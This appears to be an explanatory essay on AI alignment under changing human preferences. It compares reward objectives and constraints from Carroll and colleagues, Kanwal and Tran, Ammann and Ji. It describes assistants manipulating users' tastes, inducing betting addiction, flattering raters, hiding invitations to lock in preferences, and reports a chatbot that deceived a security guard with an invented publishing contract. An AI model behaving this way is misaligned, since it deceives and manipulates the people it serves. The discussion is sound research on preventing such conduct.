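| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ₀) | −10 | 20 | Pop |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) · R(t; θ) | −10 | 20 | Pop |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ), using only policies under which θ develops as it would under P₀ | Not allowed | 20 | Pop |
| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the current evening only | −1 on the first evening | 2 on the first evening | Pop |
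| Privileged reward, with θ* as her trained taste | Σ R(t; θ*) | 50 | 10 | Classical |
| ParetoUD | EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ, with no such policy better by one taste and at least as good by the rest | Fails, since −10 is below 20 by her starting taste | 20 and 10 | Pop |

Where outcomes are uncertain, each formula means an expected value. No mixture of the two kinds of evening beats these plans.

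Real-time reward scores each evening by the person's tastes that evening. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do something similar when they count clicks, because each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. Final reward scores every evening by the tastes the person has at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the standard training of chatbots on human feedback, in which a rater judges an answer after reading all of it, in whatever frame of mind the answer has produced. A chatbot can therefore score well by flattering the rater or by sounding authoritative.

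The initial reward objective uses the taste the student starts with. A developer would roughly follow it by first learning a user's preferences and then training a chatbot to satisfy them over long simulated conversations. The natural-shifts reward objective uses the tastes she would have had without the assistant. Two papers from 2022 proposed similar objectives. The initial and natural-shifts objectives give the same result for the student because her taste wouldn't change without the assistant.

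The constrained version of real-time reward was new. It forbids any policy that changes how her tastes develop, so the assistant could put on two evenings of classical music but not a third. Myopic reward covers only the current step, as did the objectives of most recommender systems in use when the paper came out in 2024. Chatbot training is also myopic if each full reply, rather than each fragment of text, counts as one step, so the same method can resemble two different objectives depending on how steps are defined.

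Privileged reward requires the designer to pick one taste, θ*, as the correct one. Methods that try to correct for people's biases when inferring their preferences make this choice implicitly. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition picks a θ* that nobody could reach. ParetoUD, also new, accepts a policy only if, under every reachable taste, it is at least as good as having no assistant.

These comparisons with real training methods depend on strong assumptions: the system can tell a person's preference state from what it observes, people in the same state change in the same ways, and training covers enough different states. If they fail, the learned reward mixes the judgements of many people in many conditions. Carroll and colleagues point out that this amounts to a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose.

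### The same numbers with a betting app

Three of the eight objectives favour teaching the student to love classical music, and five favour leaving her alone. The numbers don't include her wish to learn, so they would be the same for someone who had never asked for help and was happy with pop. The three may seem better because she wants to learn.

Replacing classical music with a betting app changes the name of one action in the model but none of the numbers. The student finds the first three evenings of betting dull and scores each at −1. By then she is hooked, so she scores an evening of betting at 5 and an evening of pop at 1. Because the numbers are the same as before, an assistant using real-time reward, final reward or a privileged reward based on her new taste will get her hooked, while an assistant using any of the other five will leave her alone.

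Most people would want the opposite of what they wanted before. None of the eight formulas gives the intuitive answer in both cases unless the designer uses privileged reward and changes θ* from one case to the other, which means deciding the question by hand. Carroll and colleagues make the same argument with their examples of a conspiracy theorist and a personal trainer. If an assistant starts at random in one of the two situations, any single objective will be wrong in at least one of them. A general-purpose assistant is in roughly this position all the time, since it may help with music and betting on the same day.

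The betting numbers may be unrealistic, since betting costs money and many people who can't stop would not score their evenings at 5. A better model would include the losses and the regret, which would change the answer in many real cases. But a contented gambler with money to spare is possible, and judged by real-time reward, she is no worse served than the music lover.

A more promising difference is what the student now thinks of each future taste. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who loves risk and spontaneity but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. He could treat both sets of values as preferences and keep his options open, or he could be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight. Parfit argues that when desires rest on ideals, a rational person must give priority to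 the ideals they accept now.

Parfit adds that people can expect to grow wiser, so this is not simply an argument for initial reward. Someone who can predict a particular change of mind and believes that the later view will be better justified has "in effect already changed" their mind. The student believes on the first evening that Bach is worth loving, although she doesn't enjoy him yet. She would probably regard a love of betting as a corruption. Her present ideals can therefore favour a future love of Bach and reject a future love of betting, even though the scores are identical.

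Parfit also argues against automatically trusting later selves, since many poets make worse and worse selections of their own poems in successive editions. He takes seriously the worry that it is arrogant to trust one's present values, but thinks this worry would also support giving weight to the values of other well-informed people.

The model can't state the student's judgement directly, because R_θ scores evenings and not changes of taste. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions score the move from one θ to another. Suppose the student's starting self gives a value v to acquiring a love of Bach. Under initial reward, three guided evenings followed by seven of pop would then beat ten of pop if

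−3 + 14 + v > 20

or if v is above 9. This makes the assistant teach her to love Bach, but it then plays pop for the rest of the ten evenings, because her starting taste still scores them. The designer has to decide who scores her evenings after the change as well as whether the change is welcome.

### Serving the first self

Under initial reward, an assistant gains nothing directly by changing a person's tastes, because later tastes don't count. Carroll and colleagues use a case adapted from Parfit to show why this approach still doesn't work. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. Parfit thinks most people would find it hard to believe that his old desire gave him a strong reason to write poems now.

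In the adapted version, writing poetry itself destroys the desire to be a poet. Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could get him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10, but his initial ambition counts every step as a success. An assistant using initial reward will get him writing and keep him at it for as long as it can. Its objective doesn't reward changing Derek, but it has to change him to get the reward. If we make his later misery worse, the result can be as bad as we like when measured by real-time reward.

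Natural-shifts and myopic reward also push Derek into poetry, although neither pushes the music student. Under final reward, the best policy keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him. He recovers his old ambition just in time to judge the whole period, which he rates highly. A privileged reward based on his ambition pushes him too, so only real-time reward, its constrained version and ParetoUD do not.

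The opposite problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, occurs when an assistant keeps someone's preferences from changing when they otherwise would. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a system using initial reward learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stops believing in them, the system will try to make him believe again. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because if he is still locked in, he will ask for the same thing each time.

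They also describe how this could happen in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game in which players put onions into pots and deliver finished soups. Suppose the human player at first enjoys only deliveries, but comes to enjoy any task more by doing it. A robot using initial reward would have a reason to block the player from putting even one onion into a pot, in case the player starts to enjoy handling onions. A robot using real-time reward might block the plates instead. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who learned to enjoy handling onions would have more to enjoy.

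The student faces the same risk if a friend plans to take her to three concerts. If she goes, she'll love classical music by the fourth evening and play it from then on. Judged by her starting taste, the ten evenings are then worth −10 instead of 20, so an assistant using initial reward could gain 30 points by hiding the invitations.

Natural-shifts reward scores the last seven evenings by the taste she would have acquired from the concerts, so going to the concerts and then listening at home is now worth −3 + 35 = 32. But an assistant can score 6 + 35 = 41 by keeping her from the concerts, playing pop for three evenings, and then playing classical music for the other seven. She doesn't enjoy the fourth, fifth and sixth evenings, but the objective counts each as 5 because she would have enjoyed them if the assistant hadn't interfered.

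Personalised assistants already raise a related problem when they rely on a profile of what a user used to want. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) recommends letting users depart from this inferred profile without correcting it first. The assistant could ask whether a change is intentional, but in one of the paper's studies, requiring consent reduced task completion by about as much as having the assistant firmly resist the change. The paper therefore recommends asking only when the stakes are high enough, which probably excludes playing Bach for someone whose profile lists pop.

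### How far ahead the assistant looks

A designer might hope to avoid choosing between a person's tastes by limiting how far ahead the assistant plans. An assistant that plans only for tonight has no reason to cultivate a new taste in the person for next week.

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the ways her preference state could develop, compared with doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every optimal policy does so. The definition includes side effects, so an assistant can have an incentive to influence the student without aiming to change her taste.

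With real-time reward, the student's case goes through several stages as the planning period gets longer:

| Evenings in the plan | Classical throughout | Pop throughout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 4 | There is no time to change her taste |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | Her taste can change, but the change doesn't pay |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | The plans tie |
| 7 | 17 | 14 | Changing her taste is best |
| 10 | 32 | 20 | Changing her taste is best |

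Each of the three training evenings scores 3 points less than an evening of pop, and each later evening scores 3 points more. The change therefore raises her total score only if she has more than three evenings left after the training. Under final reward, it raises the total from the third evening, because the dull training evenings are then also scored by her new taste.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for real-time reward. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, no randomness, and two possible preference states, and that a person who changes from the first to the second can't change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, then for any sufficiently long planning period, every optimal policy makes the change.

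The proof uses a policy that reaches the change as quickly as possible and then earns the higher average. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, so as the number of steps grows, the policy's average reward approaches the higher level. If there are finitely many alternatives, the policy beats all of them once the number of steps is large enough. For the student, the averages are 5 and 2. If the training scored 900 points below pop instead of 9, the assistant would still prefer it with more than 300 evenings left afterwards. An initial objection of fixed size, however strong, can therefore delay the incentive to make the change but can't remove it.

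This is a good reason to worry about real-time reward in an assistant that someone will use for years. Shorter plans remove some incentives, but Carroll and colleagues give several reasons why they aren't a general solution.

The first is that some influence raises reward immediately. In their clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement today but makes the reader lose trust in the recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods. The betting app would pose the same problem if it offered a bonus that raised the reward for each of the first three evenings from −1 to 3. An assistant using myopic reward would pick betting over pop every evening, because pop gives only 2, and the student would be hooked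 after the third.

A designer who lengthens the plan to prevent clickbait may give the system enough time to find strategies that addict users. The incentive to influence users can also appear and then disappear as plans get longer. In one example, influence is optimal for plans of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones. In a contrived example, it is optimal for every odd number of steps but no even number.

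If an assistant replans regularly, a limit on how far ahead it looks may prevent influence when the designer tests it on new users, but fail to do so once something else has changed them a little. For example, an assistant that looks five evenings ahead and replans every evening leaves the student alone at first, because guiding her towards classical music is worth 7 and playing pop is worth 10. Then a friend takes her to a concert, which counts as one of her three evenings of training. Five more evenings of classical music are now worth −2 + 15 = 13, against 10 for pop, so the assistant begins to guide her.

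It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender may choose one video at a time but rank the options by a prediction of how long the user will keep watching. If its developers repeatedly deploy it and retrain it on the results, each round improves its choices by taking into account what later choices achieve. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, this process arrives at the same policy as long-term planning.

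### Changes that every taste accepts

ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", allows influence only if it is acceptable according to every taste. This requirement resembles a condition in game theory that nobody should end up worse off for taking part. It also generalises Pettigrew's 2022 test for nudges, which is that people should agree both before and after a nudge that it benefits them. Among the policies that pass, the assistant must choose a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other policy is at least as good by every taste and better by at least one.

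This condition avoids a serious fault in real-time reward, which can favour a change that nobody wants. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the fault with a person whose scores depend on her state of mind:

| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant influences her |
|---|---|---|
| Her ordinary state | 5 | 0 |
| Her influenced state | 25 | 20 |

In both states she prefers the assistant to do nothing, so the situation isn't ambiguous. But influencing her puts her in the influenced state at the next step, where she gives every action a higher score. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50. Influencing her nine times and then stopping earns 0 in the first step, 160 over the next eight and 25 in the last, for a total of 185.

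A defender of real-time reward could reply that the person really is better off with higher scores. That depends on her using the same scale in both states, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can ensure this. The defender could also argue that a person who strongly objects to being changed should give the change a lower score. But if she can exaggerate her scores in her ordinary state to protect it, she can do the same in her influenced state, and the scores will never settle. ParetoUD avoids the problem because it compares policies separately by each taste and never adds scores across tastes.

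Carroll and colleagues give one example where ParetoUD allows a real change in preferences. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they chose, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, but ParetoUD doesn't determine which, although the choice will shape the rest of Taylor's working life.

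For the student, ParetoUD rules out the guided evenings unless the assistant can compensate her starting taste. Suppose it is so good at finding new songs that it adds 1.5 to every evening of pop by both tastes. Three evenings of classical music and seven of the improved pop then come to

−3 + 7 × 3.5 = 21.5 by her starting taste

15 + 7 × 2.5 = 32.5 by her trained taste

Both totals are higher than the 20 and 10 for doing nothing, so the assistant may now change her taste. But it may not play a fourth evening of classical music, which would reduce the first total to 17. The assistant may teach her to love Bach but must then play pop, because it can't give her what she now wants if that scores too low under her old taste.

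Tastes that the student never acquires can also prevent the assistant from acting, because the condition covers every preference state that some policy could produce, including policies the assistant would never follow. If a strange enough campaign could make her hate catchy songs, the assistant would not be allowed to find her better pop. A designer could leave such tastes out of Θ, but would have to justify each omission.

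Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, since inaction always passes. Carroll and colleagues agree that this is its main weakness. In their conspiracy, poet and personal-trainer examples, the assistant does nothing. They suggest that if no useful action passes, the designer should reconsider whether to build the system. This is sensible advice for a recommender system that nobody asked for, but less so for a teacher, because a beginner who hates practising scales would veto most music lessons based on her present taste.

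### Limits and later work

In the model, the designer already knows every taste a person could come to have and how each action changes those tastes. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn this from large numbers of people, by grouping those in the same preference state and observing how their tastes develop. The method works only if people in the same state give the same scores and change in the same ways. They argue that assuming full knowledge makes their conclusion stronger, because the objectives conflict even without uncertainty about the facts. This seems right, although a designer who is uncertain may have to choose differently from one who knows the facts.

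Several of the definitions need an action that counts as doing nothing. Staying silent can serve as that action for an assistant, but a recommender system always has to show something. Research on social media sometimes uses a chronological feed as the comparison, sometimes random recommendations and sometimes no platform at all. The choice can change whether a system counts as having influenced anyone. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treated ordinary news as the do-nothing action and admitted that this was somewhat arbitrary.

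The examples are also tiny and invented, so they prove that an objective can fail but don't show how often it fails with real people. The paper labels some results desirable and others undesirable, and acknowledges that readers may disagree with the labels.

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) observes that DR-MDPs resemble reward machines, which keep track of relevant past events and change the rewards accordingly. Its example gives a reward only if someone eats dessert after the main course. A machine for the student would count evenings of classical music and switch reward functions at the third. It wouldn't need her full history, which could make the model easier to use. The designer would still have to choose those reward functions.

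Kanwal and Tran's framework, from 2026, is the most direct extension. They accept that preferences belong inside the model, but regard influence as normal and unavoidable, so they want to govern it instead of looking for a policy that avoids it. They add the person's beliefs, b, and the design of the interaction, m:

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here x is the state of the world and a is the assistant's action. Separating a from m helps to assign responsibility. If the betting app's recommendations hook the student, the cause is a, but if the flashing bonus on its front page hooks them, the cause is m, which a designer chose.

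Instead of choosing one taste to serve, Kanwal and Tran have the assistant improve an estimate of the person's well-being within certain limits. One of these is that her final self shouldn't reject the course of events that produced her. This has the same difficulty as final reward, since a contented gambler would pass as easily as a music lover. Another limit does better with the two cases. It measures how much the layers of a person's preferences disagree at each step, adds this up over time, and requires

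Σ γᵗ · D(θₜ, xₜ, bₜ) ≤ ε

where D is the disagreement, γ can make distant conflicts count for less, and ε is the most that the designer will accept. A gambler who keeps wanting to bet while valuing security will build up a large total. The music student's wants and ideals conflict during the guided evenings and agree afterwards, so her total stops growing. But a small ε would forbid the guided evenings as well, and a gambler who had come to take pride in gambling could still pass.

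*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one person to a population. It studies how strongly AI systems should align with people's values when those values and their surroundings are changing. A personalised assistant that targets someone's current preferences can fail to keep up with changes in both that person and society.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preferences an AI system should follow when people's moral judgements shift over time. Its answer depends on why they shift. If people's later judgements are better formed, the system should take the change into account, but if people have stopped considering all the information in front of them, it might be right to ignore the change. Two people could give the same sequence of answers for these different reasons, so a designer would need evidence of why each person's judgements changed.

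## Setting limits on how the assistant may influence the person

Teaching the music student to love Bach and getting her hooked on a betting app can score the same. A designer who wants to allow the first and forbid the second therefore has to look at how each change comes about. Nora Ammann calls this the value change problem, and argues in a series of forum posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The abstract of a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same argument from three premises: people's values can change, some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change.

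### Who controls the change

For Ammann, legitimacy depends on the process, not on whether the new values are good. The word comes from political philosophy, where an election can be legitimate even if the voters choose badly. Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system shows many videos about it, and is obsessed within a few weeks.

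The test is how much each person determined the process, and whether they could have slowed it, stopped it or changed its direction. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first visits freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to turn back. Finley's case is unclear. Finley could have closed the app, but never set out to appreciate jazz, and the system probably served the company's income more than Finley's curiosity.

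This test lets a designer judge a change in a person without deciding which tastes are better. It would allow someone to come to love the hum of a refrigerator if they did so freely, which some people will find too permissive. It is also strict, because it would reject a button that instantly made everyone on Earth peaceful.

The other half of the problem is preventing legitimate change, which an assistant can do without manipulating anyone. Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse", in which people who measure what they care about start to notice only what the measure captures. Students who watch their grades, for example, may lose sight of their curiosity. If the music student's assistant reports her progress as minutes of Bach per week, she may start to focus on the minutes and never notice that she loves the viola. An assistant that suggests hobbies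 based only on a profile of her existing tastes has a similar effect, because the profile gives it no basis for suggesting anything she doesn't already value.

Choices that bind one's later self are a difficulty for Ammann's account. Suppose the student asks her assistant to lock away all her pop for ten evenings and to ignore her if she begs for it back. She determined the process at the start, but she can't redirect it on the fourth evening. If her first decision is enough to make the change legitimate, Elsa's free decision to visit the cult might be enough too. If she must be able to turn back throughout, she can't make a commitment that may be her only way through the dull evenings. Some changes are also more dangerous to stop halfway than to finish. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy will rule out some changes that would be good for people, but thinks that abandoning it would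 risk much worse.

George (1998), in *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, offers a way to separate some of these cases. He argues that ruling out a future choice leaves a person better off if it changes her preferences in a way she prefers. The case for it is much weaker if it only frustrates a later self who is thinking clearly. By that standard, locking away the student's pop records makes sense for the three guided evenings, but she should get them back if she doesn't love Bach by the end.

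### Constraints with formulas

Kanwal and Tran turn limits on influence into conditions that a designer could, in principle, check. Their assistant may use only policies that satisfy five constraints. Four have formulas. The fifth, empowerment under uncertainty, requires the assistant to protect the person's future options when it is unsure what she wants.

Inner coherence, which the previous section introduced, caps the total conflict between the layers of a person's preferences at a tolerance ε. Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure this conflict. One is to count the pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite orders. Suppose the student's identity layer favours classical music from the first evening, while her wants favour pop until the guided evenings have changed them. If each evening of conflict counts as 1 and there is no discounting, the totals are:

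| What the assistant does | Evenings of conflict |
|---|---|
| Guides her for three evenings | 3 |
| Leaves her alone | 10 |
| Talks her out of caring about Bach after the first evening | 1 |

With a tolerance of 5, the assistant may guide her but may not leave her alone. With a tolerance of 2, it may only talk her out of her aspiration. Kanwal and Tran describe the tolerance as a limit on the conflict that the system induces, but their formula also counts existing conflict. Subtracting the conflict she would have felt without the assistant would fix this. Both the guided evenings and talking her out of her aspiration would then fall easily within the limit, so inner coherence can't protect an aspiration by itself.

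Reflective endorsement asks whether the person rejects what happened when she looks back from her final preference state:

J_refl = D_refl(ξ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

D_refl measures her dissatisfaction with the course of events ξ. It is high if she can see a readily available alternative that she would have preferred. After two guided evenings, the student still has her starting taste. Judged by that taste, she has had −2 and could have had 4 from pop. If her dissatisfaction is the difference, it is 6. After the third evening, she has her trained taste. Judged by that taste, she has had 15 and could have had 3, so her dissatisfaction drops to 0. The result can therefore depend on when she is asked. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and mention that a designer could instead require approval over a longer period.

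Epistemic integrity concerns the factual beliefs that affect what someone comes to want. The expected error in each of these beliefs must not increase:

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

For example, the student might ask how likely she is to end up loving Bach. In the simple model we used earlier, a three-evening trial is worth it if the chance is above about 43%. Suppose the true figure for people like her is 30% and she believes this, but the assistant tells her it is 90% to encourage her. The Brier score, a standard measure of a forecast's error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her expected error would rise from 0.21 to 0.57, so the constraint forbids this encouragement.

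Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint only to factual errors, not to moral disagreement. They also allow an assistant to correct mistakes where the evidence is reliable, and cite their own earlier finding that students' preferences about education changed when researchers corrected false beliefs about learning. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, uses a similar rule. It does not count correcting a factual misunderstanding, or helping someone articulate values they already held, as distorting their values. But an assistant can also change someone's tastes without telling them anything false.

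### How much influence, and compared with what

Bounded influence applies to any change in preferences, whether or not false beliefs are involved. It compares how a person's preferences develop under the assistant's policy π with how they would develop under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

J_inf = Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

Here d measures the distance between the two expected preference states, B is a budget for the whole period, and δ_max is a limit for each step. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on the context. It might be minimal intervention in some cases, but in education it might be what a human tutor would do.

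To apply this to the student, we can code her starting taste as 0 and her trained taste as 1, and record her taste at the start of each of the ten evenings. The assistant changes her taste after three evenings, while a human tutor would need six.

| | Evenings 1–3 | Evenings 4–6 | Evenings 7–10 | Cumulative influence of the assistant against this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
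| Baseline: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Baseline: human tutor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With a budget of 5, the choice of baseline determines whether the assistant's plan is permitted. The plan is forbidden if the baseline is doing nothing and permitted if the baseline is the tutor, even though the assistant does the same thing in both cases.

The difference grows with time. Over a hundred evenings, the assistant's influence would be 97 measured against doing nothing but only 3 measured against the tutor, because the tutor would have brought about most of the same change. If influence is measured against doing nothing, any fixed budget will eventually forbid any lasting change. A designer could increase the budget for longer periods, but would have to justify the rate of increase.

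A do-nothing baseline also encourages delay. If the assistant plays pop for two evenings before it starts the guided ones, the student has her new taste for only the last five evenings. The cumulative influence on her is then 5, which is within the budget. Scored by her taste at the time, this plan is worth 4 − 3 + 25 = 26, compared with 32 for starting immediately. She ends up with the same new taste under both plans, but has less time to enjoy it if the assistant delays.

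Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far her taste may be from the baseline on any evening. If her taste moved by only 0.1 an evening while the baseline stayed at 0, the gap would reach 0.6 by the seventh evening and break a limit of 0.5, yet an overnight jump of 0.5 from the baseline would stay within it. To limit speed, a designer could instead limit how much the gap changes from one evening to the next.

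Comparing averages can also miss influence. Suppose a harsh course makes half its students love Bach (coded as 1) and the other half hate him (−1). The expected taste is still 0, so the measured influence compared with doing nothing is 0. The definition of influence that Carroll and colleagues use would count this case, because it compares the probabilities of the different ways a student's taste could develop.

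The measure also doesn't distinguish between good and bad influence. If a friend has invited the student to three concerts that would make her love Bach, an assistant that hides the invitations has an influence of 7. That score is useful, because hiding them would block a legitimate change. But if the friend is instead about to get her hooked on betting, an assistant that helps her stay away from it also has an influence of 7. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's present path already involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

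The designer still has to make this judgement when choosing a human baseline. An app that gets the student hooked on betting in three evenings has an influence of only 3 if the baseline is a gambling friend who would have taken six. The designer has to explain why the baseline should be a music tutor rather than a gambling friend.

### When the captured person approves

Reflective endorsement is weakest in cases like Elsa's. If the cult has succeeded, Elsa looks back on her recruitment with gratitude. The same could be true of a student whose betting app has made her want to gamble, and has made her proud of it as well. Suppose that the app changed both layers of her preferences on the same evening, and that it was always honest about the odds. Here is how she compares with the student who learned to love Bach:

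| Constraint | Student who loves Bach | Gambler who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence (evenings of conflict) | 3 | 0 |
| Reflective endorsement (dissatisfaction at the end) | 0 | 0 |
| Epistemic integrity | Passes if the assistant is honest about the course | Passes, since the app is honest about the odds |
| Bounded influence, against doing nothing | 7 | 7 |

The gambler does better than the music lover on inner coherence because betting has taken over completely, leaving her with no preferences that conflict with it. Bounded influence therefore has to rule out her case. It does so with a budget of 5 and a do-nothing baseline, but those settings also forbid the music lover's guided evenings. It gives the answers most people would want if the baseline is the tutor for music and doing nothing for betting, but the designer has then decided which change is acceptable by choosing the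 baselines.

Philosophers have had a similar disagreement about nudges. According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew objects that this test can mislead if the nudge manipulated their judgement, so Pettigrew's own test also requires approval beforehand. Requiring approval beforehand needn't rule out dull lessons, because people approve according to the utilities they use to make decisions, which can already give weight to their other selves. If the student gives her starting taste a weight of 0.4 and her trained taste a weight of 0.6, ten evenings of classical music are worth 26 to her and ten evenings of pop are worth 14, so she approves of the classical music on the first evening even though she expects not to enjoy it.

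*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recommends stronger safeguards the more power a system has to shape preferences. These include disclosure, ways to contest and reverse the system's effects, and measures of well-being that don't depend on the person's approval. The gambler's debts and sleep would be obvious measures. Reversibility is harder to interpret, because she could delete the app at any time but no longer wants to, and the same is true of the music lover's subscription. Their preferences from before they started might be more informative.

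### Preferences about preferences

Kanwal and Tran call their constraints "meta-preferences", but the designer chooses them and they are the same for everyone. The term usually refers to a person's own preferences about what she prefers. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes "preference-change preferences", which are about how her preferences form. For example, the student may want to love Bach but not want an assistant to shame her into it.

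A designer could write M(θ, θ′, k) = 1 if the person accepts a move from taste θ to taste θ′ by method k, and 0 otherwise. For the student, M might be 1 for reaching a love of Bach through guided listening, 0 for reaching it through shame, and 0 for reaching a love of betting by any method. This distinguishes a love of Bach from a love of betting, which none of the eight objectives could do without the designer deciding each case by hand. It also allows changes that the person accepts. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that recommender systems should learn what changes their users would accept, because people often consent to having their preferences changed, which a ban on all influence would ignore.

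Some limits on how an assistant influences people may be reasonable for nearly everyone. Franklin and colleagues cite an argument that subliminal influence is wrong because a person unaware of the process can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. That argument would exclude manipulation and induced addiction but allow learning and deliberate work on one's character. It would also count against an assistant that added Bach to the student's playlists without telling her, even if she had asked for help in learning to like him.

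It isn't obvious that a meta-preference should have this authority. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are just more desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. A student might want to love Bach out of snobbery or guilt, and her liking for pop might be more sincere. Franklin and colleagues partly agree, and say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also point out that idealised preferences depend on meta-preferences. For example, someone who thinks her true wishes emerge in emotional moments may reject calm, fully informed reflection as the standard.

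The best-known difficulty is a regress. If the student's wish to love Bach can justify changing her taste, an assistant might first change that wish. To judge that change, we would need a third-order preference about which wishes she wants to have about her tastes, but the assistant could change that too, so no level seems safe enough to serve as the final standard.

The economist David George answers this in *Preference Pollution*, a book about how markets shape tastes. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, most preference changes are first-order, so the person's second-order preferences stay the same and can be used to judge them. Even if her second-order preferences change, we can still make the judgement as long as they don't change in step with the first-order ones. A smoker who picks up the habit at work but still wishes she didn't want cigarettes has changed for the worse by her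 own standard, and we can say so without asking what she thinks of that wish.

This works for many everyday cases, and for the music student if her wish to love Bach stays the same throughout. It fails for Elsa and the proud gambler, whose tastes and second-order preferences changed together. Deep aspirations may raise the same problem, since someone who enters a religious order may change both what they want and what they want to want. A designer could use the second-order preferences that the person had before the assistant became involved, but an assistant that never updated those preferences could hold the person to ideals they had outgrown. It seems better to let people revise them in settings that the assistant doesn't control, such as conversations with friends or a teacher, and to treat changes that began with the assistant more cautiously.

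*Unpreferred Preferences* (George, 2001) gives a reason not to leave limits on influence to commercial developers. It argues that markets ignore people's desires about their own desires because people have no property rights in their preferences. A company that gives someone an unwanted taste for gambling can profit from it without paying her for it. Markets therefore change preferences for the worse too often and for the better too seldom, as judged by the people themselves.

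### Compressing a slow process

The student ends up with the same taste after three evenings with the assistant as after six with the tutor. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, gives a reason to care about the difference in time. Aspirations usually take shape slowly, through imitation, mistakes, comparison and disappointment. Ji worries that AI advice shortens this process by turning a vague attraction into a clear plan before the person understands what she would have to give up or what else she might do. If the student mentions that she might like classical music, an assistant can produce a twelve-week Bach course within seconds. She may follow it without finding out that choral singing was what had attracted her.

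Ji adapts Ullmann-Margalit's idea of opting, which is making a momentous choice that changes the chooser, as distinct from merely picking an option. In the "illusion of opting", people seem to make a major decision for themselves while losing the ability to question and revise it. They may drift into a life through many small steps without noticing that they have committed to it, or adopt a future that the system has shaped before they have had enough room to test it. Having many options doesn't prevent this, because the system can still influence which ones look realistic.

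One of Ji's cases concerns a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. The guard printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. In the other case, a student chooses computer science because AI makes the subject look valuable, but AI is also automating the simple programming tasks that beginners used to do.

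The guard's case is shocking, but a constraint against false beliefs would cover most of it. The computer science student is a better test of Ji's argument, because the advice could have been honest and still have made an uncertain future look settled. Even in that case, compression is hard to tell apart from good teaching, which also saves people time by warning them about dead ends, and Ji accepts that outside influence on aspirations is unavoidable. The paper has no measure of compression, and its cases don't establish how common the problem is. A designer could start by checking what the faster route leaves out. The music student probably lost nothing important by saving three evenings if she has heard several kinds of music and could still change direction. But if the assistant chose one composer for her and she never heard anything else, she has lost something that the numbers don't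 measure.

Ji proposes three requirements. "Existential honesty" requires a system to admit when it can't predict what a future will mean to the person who lives it, and giving a confidence interval doesn't satisfy this. "Ecological rationality" requires it to take account of people's circumstances, since the same career advice may be one opinion among many for a wealthy student and the only guidance available to a poor one. "Counterfactual reparation" requires companies and institutions to record the assumptions behind their advice and help people return to paths that the advice led them to abandon. This third requirement goes beyond Kanwal and Tran's constraints, which restrict what an assistant may do but don't specify what anyone owes the person if it goes wrong.

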